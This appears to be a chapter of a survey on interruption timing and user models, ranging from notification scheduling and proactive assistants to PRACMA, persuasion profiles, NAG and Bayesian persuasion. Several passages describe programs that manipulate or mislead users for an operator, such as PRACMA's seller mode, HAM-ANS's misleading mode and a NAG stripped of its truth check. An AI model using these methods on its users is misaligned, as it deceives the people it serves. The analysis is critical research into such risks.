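The calculation above compares sending an alert now with never sending it, but the program could also send it later. Under a policy called bounded deferral, the program holds an alert until the person is free or a maximum wait runs out, whichever comes first.

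Achloptas and Horvitz examined how long people stay busy, using records from 113 users at Microsoft over three working days. The users had set their own rules for what counted as busy, based on which application was active and whether there was conversation in the office. The 4,803 busy periods in the records lasted an average of 43 seconds, and the great majority ended within a minute or two.

The expected cost of waiting up to a time t is:

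W(t) = [c + f(t)] g(t) + ∫₀ᵗ f(s) [−g′(s)] ds

Here c is the value lost by interrupting a busy person, f(t) is the value lost through a delay of t, and g(t) is the probability that the person is still busy after that time. The first term covers the case where the person stays busy throughout and suffers both the delay and the interruption. The integral covers the cases where the person becomes free sooner and suffers only the delay.

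If busy periods end at a constant rate λ, the program should keep waiting as long as the message loses value more slowly than λc. Busy periods last 43 seconds on average, so λ is about 1.4 a minute. For a person whose concentration is worth 50 cents (c), the limit is about 70 cents a minute. The email in the example loses only 1 cent a minute, so the program should wait until the person is free, which would cost less than a cent on average, compared with 33 cents for interrupting at once. A maximum wait matters for messages that suddenly become urgent, such as a change of room for a meeting that starts in ten minutes.

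The waits may be somewhat longer than Achloptas and Horvitz suggest. In a smaller study they filmed two office workers, whose most demanding periods lasted 21 and 202 seconds on average. They put the expected wait for a message that arrives during such a period at 11 and 101 seconds, about half of each mean. Half the mean is too low when the periods vary in length, because a message is more likely to arrive during a long period than a short one. In the study of 113 users, the lengths had a standard deviation of 52 seconds, which implies an average wait of about 53 seconds, though that is still short. A more serious doubt is whether those users were really free, since under such rules someone could count as free just by switching to another window.

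### Timing alerts for the operator's benefit

Suppose a social network's notice is worth 2 cents to the person in the email example. By that person's values, NEVA is 2 − 33, or −31 cents. If the operator earns 20 cents a visit, and the notice would raise the probability of a visit from 0.3 to 0.5, the operator expects to gain 4 cents by sending it. The operator's calculation leaves out the 33-cent cost of the interruption because the user bears it.

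LinkedIn, the professional social network, has used a calculation of this general kind. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A State Transition Model for Mobile Notifications via Survival Analysis*, predict how long it will be until a person next opens the app. This is close to the inspection interval in the email example, where it served to work out how long an urgent message would go unread. LinkedIn used it to find out how much a notification would increase the probability of a visit:

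ΔF = P(visit | send) − P(visit | not send)

The researchers trained the model on a week of records from hundreds of millions of users. They tested it only on "badge" notifications for news that could wait, such as a contact's birthday. A badge changes only the number on the app's icon. Every four hours, the system divided ΔF by the probability of an unprompted visit and sent the notification if the result passed a threshold.

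In a week-long test, this timing produced 1.86 per cent more visits than sending notifications immediately. Visits in which people looked at their notifications rose by 6.19 per cent, and the click rate on notifications rose by 2.51 per cent. These changes are small for any one person, but they are good evidence that timing alone can change behaviour, because the test was randomised and took place in normal use.

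Yuan and colleagues say that their method brings more value to users, but all four of their measures count visits or clicks. The sending rule has no term for what the person was doing when the badge appeared. The system did first discard notifications that people were unlikely to click, and the model favoured longer gaps between notifications. The researchers also warn that badly timed notifications may lead people to switch them off. That gives the operator a reason to respect people's attention, but only as far as annoyance reduces visits. Yuan and colleagues add that a shopping app could use the same method with purchases as the reward.

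In *When Attention is not Scarce*, Pielot, Dingler and colleagues (2015) looked for moments when people have attention to spare. They collected 4,398 reports of boredom from 54 phone users, along with records of their phone use. Bored people tended to have gone longer without an incoming call and to have checked their notifications more recently. Given one bored moment and one other moment, the resulting models could identify the bored one about 75 to 83 per cent of the time.

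The researchers then installed the detector on the phones of 16 other people and had it suggest articles from BuzzFeed, an entertainment and news site. The median participant opened 20.5 per cent of the suggestions sent when the detector judged them bored, and 8 per cent of the rest. They read for at least 30 seconds after 15 per cent of the suggestions in the first group and 4 per cent in the second. Pielot and colleagues call the findings preliminary. The sample was small, the detector was often wrong, and boredom can't be assigned at random, so something else about those moments may explain the difference.

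The researchers propose using the same detector to prompt bored people to clear their to-do lists or just sit and think. They also point out that knowing when someone is bored has commercial value.

A larger study, *Beyond Interruptibility* (Pielot, Cardoso and colleagues, 2017), put the commercial aim first. It argues that earlier research had concentrated on avoiding bad moments, whereas companies that depend on advertising or upgrades need moments when people will stay and engage. For about four weeks, 337 people received notifications that led to a short mood questionnaire, with games, news or other content offered below it. The researchers were recording whether participants took up this content, but the participants believed the questionnaire was the purpose of the study.

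Their model's predictions of engagement were right 66.6 per cent more often than a simple baseline's, and about five times as often when the model also used data on a person's past behaviour. People had engaged with the content after only about 4 per cent of the notifications, so even the better model's predictions would probably be wrong more often than right. The researchers hoped to predict engagement regardless of the content offered, so that one timing service could work for many products, but such a service would be as useful to a casino as to a health app.

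Better timing does not always increase engagement. Pielot and colleagues describe a trial on Yahoo! JAPAN with more than 680,000 users, in which the app held notifications until a natural break in phone use. Average response time fell from 54 minutes to 27, but the increase in clicks was not statistically significant.

An operator might also look for moments when people examine an offer less carefully. Suppose that seeing a subscription offer is worth −50 cents to a person who is concentrating, +10 when they have time to compare prices, and −5 when they are tired and likely to accept a poor deal. The operator expects to earn 1, 4 and 12 cents in those states. A program that serves the user will make the offer when they have time to compare prices, while one that serves the operator will wait until they are tired. Neither interrupts concentrated work, so the operator's program may seem considerate.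 The phone studies don't show that this happens, because none of them measured how carefully people judged what they opened.

Research on shops also examines when a system should speak or stay silent. The system in *See, Foresee, Act* (2026) forecasts how a shopper would respond to each of five interventions, one of which is to hold back.

### When current assistants should speak

Assistants built on language models have revived Horvitz's question, because they can offer help with almost anything at almost any moment. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, update his rule by using two probabilities, that the user needs help and that the user would accept it. The assistant speaks if:

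p(accept) ≥ C_FA / [C_FA + p(need) × C_FN]

C_FA is the cost of a false alarm, an offer that the user turns down. C_FN is the cost of failing to offer help that the user needed and would have accepted. If the two costs are equal and the user certainly needs help, the assistant offers it when the probability of acceptance is at least 0.5. This threshold rises to 0.70 when the probability of need is 0.43, and to 0.83 when the probability of need is 0.2.

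Fu and colleagues tested the method on 233 recorded sequences of coding, writing and everyday activity. A panel of three language models judged when help was warranted, and it agreed with human volunteers in 89 per cent of a sample. When the assistant used the probabilities of both need and acceptance, 22.9 per cent of its interventions were unwarranted, compared with 29.1 per cent using need alone and 62.5 per cent using acceptance alone. The precision reported beside that last figure implies about 54 per cent instead, which is still more than double the rate using both. An operator who rewards an assistant only for accepted offers leaves need out of the decision, and the version that did so performed by far the worst in this test.

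Even the full formula counts an offer as a false alarm only if the user declines it, so it doesn't penalize offers that the user accepts but doesn't need. An offer with a 0.9 probability of acceptance meets the threshold even if the probability that the user needs help is only 0.2. An assistant could therefore meet the threshold by making its offers more persuasive.

The rule also depends on calibration, meaning that events given a probability of 0.7 happen about 70 per cent of the time. When Fu and colleagues applied their formula to a model without the special training, the formula did worse than a fixed threshold of 0.5. A program that consistently overestimates need will interrupt too often even if its utilities exactly match the user's.

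Evidence from people at work is more limited. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) added unprompted suggestions to a JetBrains programming tool. Fifteen professional developers used the tool for five days on their own projects, and it intervened 229 times.

| When the tool intervened | Interventions | Developer engaged | Developer dismissed it |
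|---|---|---|---|
| After the developer committed (saved as finished) a set of changes | 155 | 52% | not given here |
| After an unclear request to the AI | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the developer rejected an AI edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |

One developer said the suggestions after a rejected edit felt "like advertisement". Kuo and colleagues conclude that people welcome help at natural breaks in their work. Their results fit that explanation, but the suggestions differed in content as well as timing. After a commit, the tool offered to review finished code, while after a rejected edit it offered more help from an AI that had just disappointed the developer.

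Developers took an average of 45 seconds to respond to code in chats the tool started and 101 seconds in chats they started themselves. Kuo and colleagues see this as a sign that well-timed help is easier to understand. It could also mean that developers checked the code less carefully when the tool started the chat, or that they brought harder problems to the chats they started. A faster response was not necessarily a better one, because the timing covered only code that developers accepted or copied, and just 27 per cent of participants rated the suggestions as reliable.

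The right moment to interrupt also depends on how far a person's thinking has progressed, which is hard to observe from outside. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026), 13 of 16 participants agreed that the assistant SpotMe generally intervened at appropriate moments, but one participant felt pressure when it responded to a half-formed thought, and another wanted it to think further ahead. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) tests timing in group chats by keeping the AI's contribution fixed and comparing when it appears with participants' preferences. Many earlier tests assumed there was a single correct moment, and they often used artificial conversations.

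*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) describes a two-week study of 18 users in which timing accounted for 40 per cent of the variation in whether people accepted an intervention. Users accepted identical suggestions three times as often when they considered the moment appropriate, such as after expressing frustration, as when they considered it inappropriate, such as in the middle of a task. The users judged which moments were appropriate, so they may have approved of the timing because they liked the suggestion. If the effect is real, an operator could get more suggestions accepted by waiting for signs of frustration, without improving the suggestions.

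## Why early designers treated the capability as benign

The papers on Lumière and LookOut assume that the program works for the person using it. Neither considers an operator who waits for signs of frustration before making an offer. Horvitz and colleagues describe Lumière's overall goal as taking automated actions "to optimize the user's expected utility". They define a user's needs as information or actions that would save time or effort in reaching the user's own goals.

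Horvitz built the assumption into his decision rule. He wrote that a program should act on its own only when acting has a higher expected value "for the user" than not acting, and that comparing the probability with the threshold shows whether a service is "in the best interest of the user". That follows only if all four utilities are the user's. The formula does not require this, as the example of the paid help window showed.

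On this premise, a program can fail only by serving the user badly. Horvitz lists the main problems with the software agents of his day: they guessed users' goals poorly, gave too little weight to costs and benefits, acted at the wrong time, and gave users too few chances to direct them or correct their results. He doesn't list the possibility that a program could guess correctly and act at the right time, but serve someone other than the user.

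Horvitz's remedies matched the problems on this list. One of his twelve principles asks designers to limit the consequences of wrong guesses, and another asks for the courtesies people would expect from "a benevolent assistant". He wanted LookOut to behave like a "courteous butler" who notices when the user is too busy to reply and withdraws. If the user ignored Lumière's help window, it displayed an apology and disappeared, and the program did not offer help again until its estimate of the most likely topics changed. Even when wrong advice distracted people in the Lumière study, Horvitz and colleagues treated the result as a loss of efficiency.

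The comparison with a butler assumes that the software serves only its user's interests. A butler works for the household that pays him, so the household has reason to worry only about his manners and judgement, not his loyalty. Software comes from a company that may also serve other customers.

### A program that played the seller

Other researchers in the field had already considered that a user model might serve interests other than the user's. *User Modeling* (Kobsa, 1993), a survey from the year Lumière began, noted that researchers had used user models almost exclusively to make systems more cooperative, and warned that the models could also influence people in a company's interests. Its example was HAM-ANS, a hotel-booking system that Anthony Jameson and Wolfgang Wahlster had described in 1982. The system had a "non-cooperative mode" in which it deliberately misled people about the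 rooms.

Kobsa wanted designers to tell users that a system might represent a company's interests. People who saw it as the company's representative rather than an objective expert could then protect themselves as they would with a human representative.

Jameson later worked with colleagues in Saarbrücken on PRACMA, a program that discusses a used car in ordinary language and can play either the buyer or the seller. *Cooperating to Be Noncooperative* (Jameson, Kipper and colleagues, 1994) describes a seller that forms a model of the buyer "even while using this model to manipulate the buyer's impressions". According to Ndiaye and Jameson, the buyer wants the best possible information, while the seller wants a sale whether or not the car suits the buyer.

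*Adaptive Provision of Evaluation-Oriented Information* (Jameson, Schäfer and colleagues, 1995) explains how PRACMA models a car buyer. In this model, a buyer scores each attribute of a car from 0 to 10, multiplies each score by a weight for how important the attribute is to them, and adds up the results. For example, a mileage under 10,000 might score 10, and one between 40,000 and 50,000 might score 3. A particular buyer's weights are uncertain, so PRACMA uses a Bayesian network to assign probabilities to the possible values.

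Before telling the buyer that the mileage is 40,000, the program predicts how far the remark will move the buyer's opinion of the car. Jameson and colleagues call this the evaluation shift. In simplified form:

evaluation shift = importance of the attribute × (score after the remark − score the buyer expected)

Suppose mileage carries 5 per cent of the total weight, and the buyer expects a mileage worth 1 point. Learning that the mileage is worth 3 points then raises the buyer's opinion of the car by 0.05 × 2, or 0.1 on the ten-point scale. A fact the buyer already expects has no effect, so there is little point in praising the low mileage of a car the buyer knows is only a few weeks old.

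The network also predicts what the buyer will say, and PRACMA can use the actual reply to update its estimates. If the buyer answers "That's good", the estimated probability that the shift was positive rises close to 1. PRACMA also raises its estimates of how much this buyer cares about mileage and about overall reliability, and slightly changes its estimate of what customers in general care about. When a buyer stays silent, the program can calculate how much information it would gain by asking for an opinion.

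As the seller, PRACMA scores each possible comment by the expected shift in the buyer's evaluation, how true the comment is, and how well it fits the conversation. It then adds the value to the seller of the buyer's likely reply. To predict that reply, it runs a second copy of itself as the buyer, using its estimates of this buyer's knowledge and priorities.

Ndiaye and Jameson give an example in which the seller has just mentioned the back seats. Saying that the car has four doors would make the best immediate impression. But the program predicts that if it mentions the car's size, the buyer will ask about the doors anyway, so it talks about size. A more careful version considers several possible replies from the buyer. One is a question about fuel consumption, a major weakness of this car, and that possibility makes size the worst of the three candidate comments.

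The seller also gives extra value to comments likely to draw praise from the buyer. Ndiaye and Jameson explain in a footnote that buyers who hear themselves praise a car will come to see themselves as liking it, and so be more inclined to buy it.

Jameson and colleagues' 1995 paper presents the same network as a way to help people make their own judgements. Suppose PRACMA predicts that mentioning fuel consumption would shift a buyer's opinion by −0.4, mileage by +0.1 and the number of doors by +0.05. An adviser who wants the buyer to know what matters most should begin with fuel consumption, which has the largest effect in either direction. A seller can steer the buyer without saying anything false by beginning with mileage and hoping that fuel consumption doesn't come up.

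Ndiaye and Jameson describe PRACMA as a testbed and report no trial of whether its choices changed real buyers' minds. It is therefore good evidence of what researchers could conceive and build in the mid-1990s, but not of how well it would have worked. The Lumière paper cites a 1996 survey by Jameson on uncertainty in user modelling, so its authors knew at least some of his work. The idea of conflicting aims was available to them, so their silence about it probably reflects the product they had in mind.

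### The conditions that made the premise reasonable

Lumière and LookOut had several features that kept the user's interests and the program's behaviour close together. Only some were deliberate.

| Condition in the 1990s | What it depended on | Does it hold for a language-model assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Users could set thresholds or utilities | Design choice | In part |
| The program had few possible actions | Design choice and limited technology | No |
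| It made weak inferences about narrow tasks | Mostly limited technology | No |
| It stored little about the user | Design choice and limited technology | Not if it keeps a memory |
| It did not learn its utilities from behaviour | Design choice | Not under common training methods |
| Customers paid for a licence | Business decision | Depends on the operator |

Lumière gave users limited control through a "volume control" in its help window, which let them change the threshold at which help appeared. In the previous section's example, a user who raised the threshold from 0.25 to 0.5 would have cancelled the effect of the operator's payment on when the window opened. The control did not affect which topic the window recommended, so it would not have protected users from a company that paid to appear first. People can now tell an assistant in plain words how they want it to behave, but they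 usually cannot change the operator's instructions or the reward used in training.

A designer can examine every action on a short list in advance, but nobody can examine every sentence a language model might write. LookOut could open a calendar, ask a question or wait, and a user who saw the wrong week could close the calendar. A short list may offer less protection than it seems to, however, because PRACMA could favour the seller of a car by choosing among just three comments about it. Lumière's users were safer mainly because every action on its list was meant to help them with a spreadsheet.

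Lumière estimated whether someone was having trouble with charts or fonts, and had no variables for what they feared or could be talked into. At the time, it was unclear whether a program could ever estimate such things. Kobsa reports a 1990 experiment in which people tried to predict which newspaper articles would interest others. The researcher concluded that the results cast doubt on whether people could predict such preferences, let alone computers.

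Lumière's designers were working to overcome its weak inference, which they did not regard as a safeguard. They planned to track users' gaze, learn from records of use, and ask people about their goals. Their general diagram also allowed for evidence from a camera and a microphone. The later assistant that Horvitz helped develop, which detected a wedding invitation and found a suit to rent, achieved much of what they wanted, but it also removed one of the limits that had made the earlier software harmless.

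Lumière kept only a small profile of each user's skills, but a much larger store had already been proposed. Kobsa describes Jon Orwant's 1991 proposal for a "personalization server" that would constantly gather information from people's everyday work and supply it to any program designed to adapt to them. An assistant that remembers months of conversation can hold similar information in people's own words.

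Some early programs did learn from what users did afterwards. LookOut kept updating its estimates of which emails called for the calendar and how long to wait, on a schedule the user could set. This improved its predictions but did not change the utilities, which the designers or the user had set. By contrast, developers now commonly train language models on which replies people prefer, so users' reactions can help determine the objective itself.

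### Paying by licence

Microsoft charged for Office 97 and earned nothing extra when someone spent another minute in a help window. If anything, better help made the product more attractive, so the company's interests mostly matched the user's, though the same window could have promoted an upgrade. Still, Microsoft had much less reason to hold a user's attention than a company funded by advertising.

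A dispute at Microsoft in June 2026 shows that a company that depends little on advertising can still be tempted to make its products addictive. *Should AI Be Addictive?* (Battelle, 2026) reports that a vice-president wrote in an internal memo that the team's goal was to "make people addicted" to Scout, a new assistant that carries out work tasks. The memo leaked to 404 Media, a technology news site. Battelle notes that Microsoft has the smallest advertising business of the big technology companies.

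Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, rejected the goal in a memo of his own, calling it "absolutely a non goal". *Microsoft literally wants to 'make people addicted' to AI* (Simons, 2026) quotes the company as saying it wanted to give people "more time back", not more screen time. Simons found this hard to reconcile with the original wording.

The leaked memo is evidence of what one executive wanted, and Nadella's reply is evidence that the head of the company did not endorse it, but neither shows how Scout behaves. A software company nonetheless has a plausible reason for such a goal. A one-off licence brings in the same money however often the customer uses the program, but subscription income depends on customers renewing. Customers renew software because it is useful, but also because they feel unable to do without it.

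### What the designers could fairly claim

The early designers have a good defence, because they wrote the utilities by hand. Someone who enters four utilities into LookOut knows whose preferences they are supposed to represent. If an employer wanted the program to favour a sponsor, somebody would have to change a number or add a term, and a colleague reading the code could find the change.

PRACMA supports this argument, although it served the seller. One of its functions scores a buyer's reply by how positive it is about the car, so anyone who reads that function can see what the seller wants. HAM-ANS likewise had a distinct mode for misleading people. A trained objective may not be visible in the code this way, a problem discussed later in connection with assistants that have their own objectives.

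The defence is weaker for users, because a buyer talking to PRACMA could not inspect its functions, and the designer's knowledge of whose utilities they represented would not have helped the buyer if the designer worked for the dealer. To address this, Kobsa's guidelines called for designers to tell users that a system models them and may serve other interests.

The designers also had more immediate problems. The Office Assistant's reception confirmed that annoying people was a serious risk. Kobsa also worried about privacy. He thought that misusing information about people's long-term characteristics was probably more serious than misusing information about passing ones, and he opposed using inferred goals to check whether people had acceptable reasons for using a computer. It was also unclear whether user models were worth building. Kobsa found that researchers in the 1980s had hardly tested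 whether the models were useful, though several studies in the early 1990s gave encouraging results.

The assumption that user models were benign was sound for a program that offered spreadsheet help under its user's control. But it was incomplete as a general view of user models even in 1993, as Kobsa had said in print.

### Horvitz's later warnings

Horvitz, now Microsoft's chief scientific officer, has since paid more attention to harmful uses of AI. On his website, he lists work on disinformation, interactive deepfakes and the risks that AI poses to freedoms. Disinformation and deepfakes mostly involve people using AI to deceive other people, rather than an assistant steering its own user.

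He came closer to that subject in *A Narrowing Window to Understand AI*, a 2026 editorial in *Science* with Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* reports their argument that AI's understanding of people is growing while people's understanding of AI shrinks. The article also says that AI systems can model human fear, uncertainty and the need to belong. A companion for lonely people would need to recognise those states, and the same ability would be just as useful to a seller like PRACMA.

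The warning is consistent with the 1999 principles, which were guidance on how to help people and included no claim that a user model could serve only its user. But it departs from the assumption that a program's main weakness is how little it can infer about the person using it.

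## Predicting which message will change a user's mind

PRACMA could predict how a remark would influence a car buyer because its designers had described cars, buyers and buyers' priorities in detail. A program can also predict reactions with much less detail by counting which kinds of appeal have worked on a person before, modeling the person's mistakes in reasoning, or estimating how much evidence the person needs before acting.

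### Counting which appeals work

The psychologist Robert Cialdini sorted techniques of influence into six principles. People tend to return favours, value what is scarce, defer to authority, stay consistent with what they have said, do what others do, and say yes to those they like. These tendencies describe a population, and individuals differ a great deal. *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention* (Kaptein and van Halteren, 2012) cites a finding that appeals to authority raise compliance on average but can backfire for up to 35 per cent of people. A persuasion profile records how well each kind of appeal is likely to work on one person.

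To build a profile, a program has to recognise the same person each time, make the same request in several ways, and measure whether the person complied. Kaptein and van Halteren imagine a building whose owner wants visitors to take the revolving door, which keeps the heat in, instead of the sliding door beside it. A camera recognises a visitor, a screen shows a message, and the camera records which door the visitor takes.

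After a few visits, the program has a count of successes for each appeal, but a few visits say little. It therefore combines the person's own record with the average for everyone:

estimate = (k + Mμ) / (n + M)

Here the person has complied k times out of n, μ is the appeal's average success rate, and M is the number of observations the average counts as. In this Beta-Binomial model, a Beta distribution represents the program's uncertainty about the success rate, and the program updates that distribution by Bayes' rule after each new response.

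Suppose M is 10, and the program has tried two appeals six times each. (The numbers are illustrative.)

| Appeal | Average for everyone | This person's record | Raw rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority ("experts recommend this") | 0.5 | 1 of 6 | 0.17 | (1 + 5) / 16 = 0.375 |
| Consensus ("most people do this") | 0.4 | 5 of 6 | 0.83 | (5 + 4) / 16 ≈ 0.56 |

Appeals to authority work better on most people, but the program now predicts that appeals to consensus will work better on this person. Its estimates are closer together than the raw rates because the pattern in six responses could easily be due to chance.

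The program draws one random number from each appeal's Beta distribution and sends the appeal with the higher number. With these two distributions, it would still try authority about 14 per cent of the time. If it always sent the appeal with the higher estimate, it might never correct an early estimate for authority that was too low by chance. As responses accumulate, the distributions narrow and the program settles on the appeal that works best.

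This method doesn't require information about why an appeal works or whether it gives the person a good reason. Kaptein and van Halteren note that people often respond to such cues as a mental shortcut, and that the shortcut can be sensible. A product that is nearly out of stock may well be one that earlier customers thought was good. The shortcut fails when a shop says stock is low while its warehouse is full, but the profile would record a success in either case.

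### The trial with 1,129 users

Kaptein and van Halteren tested persuasion profiles on a commercial fitness service in the first half of 2011. Customers wore an activity monitor and had to plug it into a computer to upload their data. Anyone who hadn't uploaded for three days received an email reminder, and another after six days. The program could add a sentence appealing to authority, consensus or scarcity. A reminder counted as a success if the user uploaded data within 24 hours of opening it.

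The researchers assigned users at random to four groups. One group always received an appeal to authority, because 80 people had previously rated those messages the most motivating. The analysis covered the 1,129 users who received at least three reminders.

| Group | Successful reminders | Users who dropped out | Fall in the odds of success with each further reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reminder (control) | 28.5% | 25.1% | 5.3% |
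| Authority every time | 24.2% | 26.0% | 5.7% |
| Appeal chosen at random | 25.6% | 20.8% | 3.7% |
| Appeal chosen from the profile (adaptive) | 26.3% | 18.9% | 1.5% |

The plain reminder had the highest raw success rate, 28.5 per cent against 26.3 per cent for the adaptive group. The standard errors were about 1.6 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Across the four groups, the choice of message made no significant difference to the overall success rate.

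The result that favours the profiles is in the last column, which converts the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model into odds. Reminders became less effective as people received more of them, but the decline was slower in the adaptive group than in the control group (p = 0.017) or the authority group (p = 0.006). Over ten reminders, the odds of success would fall by about 14 per cent in the adaptive group and 42 per cent in the control group. The model had no term for differences between the groups at the start, so this result depends more on the model's assumptions than the raw rates do.

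The difference between the adaptive group and the random group was not significant (p = 0.13). That comparison matters most because both groups received a variety of messages, but only the adaptive group had a profile. People may tire of reading the same email, so the trial doesn't show whether knowing the person helped or whether variety was enough. Dropout was also lowest in the adaptive group, but the differences between groups were not significant (p = 0.15).

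Users probably differed in which appeals worked on them. No appeal beat the others on average, but the statistical model fitted significantly better when it let each appeal's effect vary from person to person. The program had little data for learning these differences. Users received about nine reminders on average, spread over four kinds of message in the adaptive group, which left two or three responses to each kind. The researchers also gave the starting averages little weight, equivalent to an M of about 1.5. With that value, the estimates in the earlier example would be 0.23 for authority and 0.75 for consensus, so a few lucky responses could change the program's choice.

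The decline in effectiveness also makes an appeal that the program happens to try late look weaker than one it tried early, even if both work equally well on that person.

### The same means for any end

Adaptive messages have had more favourable results in online shops. *Adaptive Persuasive Messages in an E-Commerce Setting* (Kaptein, 2011) compared a shop that learned profiles of its customers with a version that did not adapt, and the adaptive version brought in more revenue. *Automated adaptive selling* (Kaptein, McFarland and Parvinen, 2018) reported three more field studies with online retailers. Click-through rates rose significantly when the site adapted its appeals to the customer, as a salesperson would in conversation. These results are better evidence than the reminder trial that adaptation can change behaviour, but Kaptein took part in all of this work, and other groups would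 need to replicate it. Revenue and clicks also measure only what the shop gained, so it is unclear whether customers were glad to have what they bought.

The move from a fitness service to a shop illustrates an argument in Kaptein and Dean Eckles's 2010 paper *Selecting Effective Means to Any End*. Principles such as authority and consensus concern how someone makes a request, and each can accompany almost any request. A fitness coach can use expert advice to get someone to exercise, and a shop can use it to sell them a watch. The operator can change the program's purpose just by changing which response it counts as a success.

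The argument is sound for the method, but the evidence does not fully support it for the profiles. Someone might defer to a coach about exercise and ignore an expert on insurance. To show that a profile carries over, researchers would have to build it with one kind of request and test it with another, which the reminder trial did not do. Kaptein and van Halteren do expect a principle's effect on a person to help predict its effect in other settings.

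Profiles can also help users. People buy a fitness monitor to change their own behaviour, so a program that finds the appeal that works for them helps them reach a goal they chose. A shop's customers usually haven't asked anyone to change their behaviour.

Customers may also be unaware that the profile exists. *Personalizing persuasive technologies* (2015) describes profiles built from behaviour as well as from questionnaires about how people respond to different strategies. People who fill in a questionnaire at least know that they are supplying information, but people profiled from their behaviour, such as walking through a revolving door, may not.

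### An argument that has to pass two tests

A system that uses a persuasion profile chooses an appeal without checking whether it is a good argument. In the 1990s, researchers at Monash University in Australia built a program that did check, called the Nice Argument Generator (NAG). *Bayesian Reasoning in an Abductive Mechanism for Argument Generation and Analysis* (Zukerman, McConachy and Korb, 1998) defines a nice argument as one that is both persuasive to its audience and strong by proper standards of reasoning.

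NAG keeps two sets of Bayesian networks. One is a user model, which represents what the user believes and how they reason. The other is a normative model, which represents the program's own best information and correct inference from it. The operator supplies a claim and a target range of belief for each model. NAG then works in a cycle:

1. It gathers propositions related to the claim and links them into an argument.
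2. It calculates how strongly the argument supports the claim in each model.
3. If either result falls short of its target, it looks for more support and tries again.
4. When both results are in range, it removes any proposition the argument can do without, and presents what remains.

An argument may start only from premises that have enough support in both models. In the main example, NAG argues that a large asteroid struck the Earth about 65 million years ago. Its first attempt has only one acceptable premise, a widespread deposit of the metal iridium, and belief in the claim stays too low. On the next cycle, NAG links the extinction of the dinosaurs and the spread of giant sequoias to the impact through a sudden cooling of the climate, and the argument reaches both targets.

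Zukerman and her colleagues showed versions of this argument to 32 people on the web. Of those who started with no opinion or a wrong one, 58 per cent moved to the correct belief about the asteroid, and 92.5 per cent came to believe, correctly, that asteroids are rich in iridium. Only the shift on iridium was statistically significant. The test suggests that NAG could produce readable, fairly convincing arguments, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show that the user model made them more convincing.

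The user model also includes common human reasoning errors. Korb, McConachy and Zukerman's *A Cognitive Model of Argumentation* describes three: giving too much weight to evidence for what one already believes, being too sure about very likely or unlikely events, and ignoring how common something is. One setting records which of these weaknesses a user has. Another, the "system attitude", controls how far NAG may exploit them.

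In one example, a professor on a hiring committee already thinks well of a candidate, Dr. A, who has good qualifications and publications but interviewed badly. In the normative model, these facts give a probability of 0.7 that she will publish often. The professor starts at 0.8 and barely counts the interview, so the same facts raise his estimate to 0.9. If the setting allows NAG to use his bias, it can stop there, leaving him more confident than the evidence warrants. Otherwise, it has to find further evidence.

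A model of someone's errors can also help that person reason better. After seeing that a candidate, Dr. C, comes from a weak university, another professor is about to reject him without reading on. NAG predicts this overconfidence and builds a fuller argument than it would for a more careful reader, adding the candidate's measured ability and his book contract. Korb and colleagues admit that their models of these errors are simple, and note that small changes in how someone presents a problem can make an error appear or disappear.

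### What is left without the second test

A well-known puzzle that Korb and colleagues use to explain the third error also shows what the normative model contributes. In a certain city, 15 per cent of the cabs are Blue and 85 per cent are Green. A witness to an accident, who identifies colours correctly 80 per cent of the time, reports that the cab was Blue. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it was Blue is:

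(0.8 × 0.15) / (0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.85) ≈ 0.41

Most people answer 0.8, because they ignore how few cabs are Blue.

Suppose the Green company's lawyer wants a juror to believe there is at least a 0.75 probability that the cab was Blue, and sets that target in both models. The witness's report would convince the juror, but it raises the probability to only 0.41 in the normative model. NAG must then search for other evidence, and if there is none, it has no argument to present.

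Without the normative model, the program would present the witness's report and stop, because the report alone is enough to persuade the juror. The program would have only a model of the juror, a target for the juror's belief, and a search for the shortest argument that reaches the target. The premises would no longer have to be true, because only the juror would have to believe them. If the juror wrongly thought that most cabs were Blue, the program could build on that mistake. A developer could make this possible just by removing the normative check, without adding an instruction to deceive.

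PRACMA's scoring let a large enough expected effect on the buyer outweigh a comment's lack of truth. NAG's target range is a requirement that persuasiveness cannot offset, but it is only as reliable as the information in the normative model. An operator can also relax it by lowering the target or changing the system attitude.

Even a strict truth test protects people only from weak arguments. A message can pass the test even if the belief it produces serves someone else's purpose, or if it leaves out information the person would have wanted to know.

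### Persuading a rational person without lying

A persuader who never lies can still gain by choosing what the other person finds out, even if that person makes no errors in reasoning. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how much the persuader can gain. In their model, a sender chooses a source of information, and a receiver sees the result and decides what to do. The receiver knows what the sender wants and how the information came about.

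"Bayesian Persuasion" opens with the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. Thirty per cent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor must report everything the investigation finds, but can choose which tests to run and which witnesses to call. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30 per cent of cases. The best investigation for the prosecutor implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Half of the defendants it implicates are guilty, so the judge convicts all of them, or 60 per cent of everyone tried.

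The same reasoning applies to a shop. Suppose a product has a 0.3 probability of suiting any given shopper. Half of the shoppers are "ready" and buy if that probability reaches 0.5, while the other half are "cautious" and need 0.75. The seller offers a free trial of whatever length it chooses. Everyone the product suits enjoys the trial. Some people it doesn't suit also enjoy it because it ends before they run into problems, and a shorter trial increases their number.

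If the product suits 300 of 1,000 cautious buyers, the seller can set the trial's length so that those 300 and 100 of the other 700 enjoy it. The probability that the product suits someone who enjoyed the trial is then 0.75 (300 / 400), which is just enough for a cautious buyer, so 40 per cent buy. For ready buyers, the seller can shorten the trial until 300 of the 700 enjoy it. The probability then falls to 0.5, which is still enough for a ready buyer, so 60 per cent buy.

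Bayes' rule imposes only one limit on the seller. The receiver's possible posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, must average out to the prior. In the case of cautious buyers, 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.3. If a disappointing trial leaves people certain that the product is wrong for them, the largest share of people the seller can persuade is:

share who buy = prior / probability needed to buy

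This gives 0.3 / 0.75 = 0.4 for cautious buyers and 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 for ready ones.

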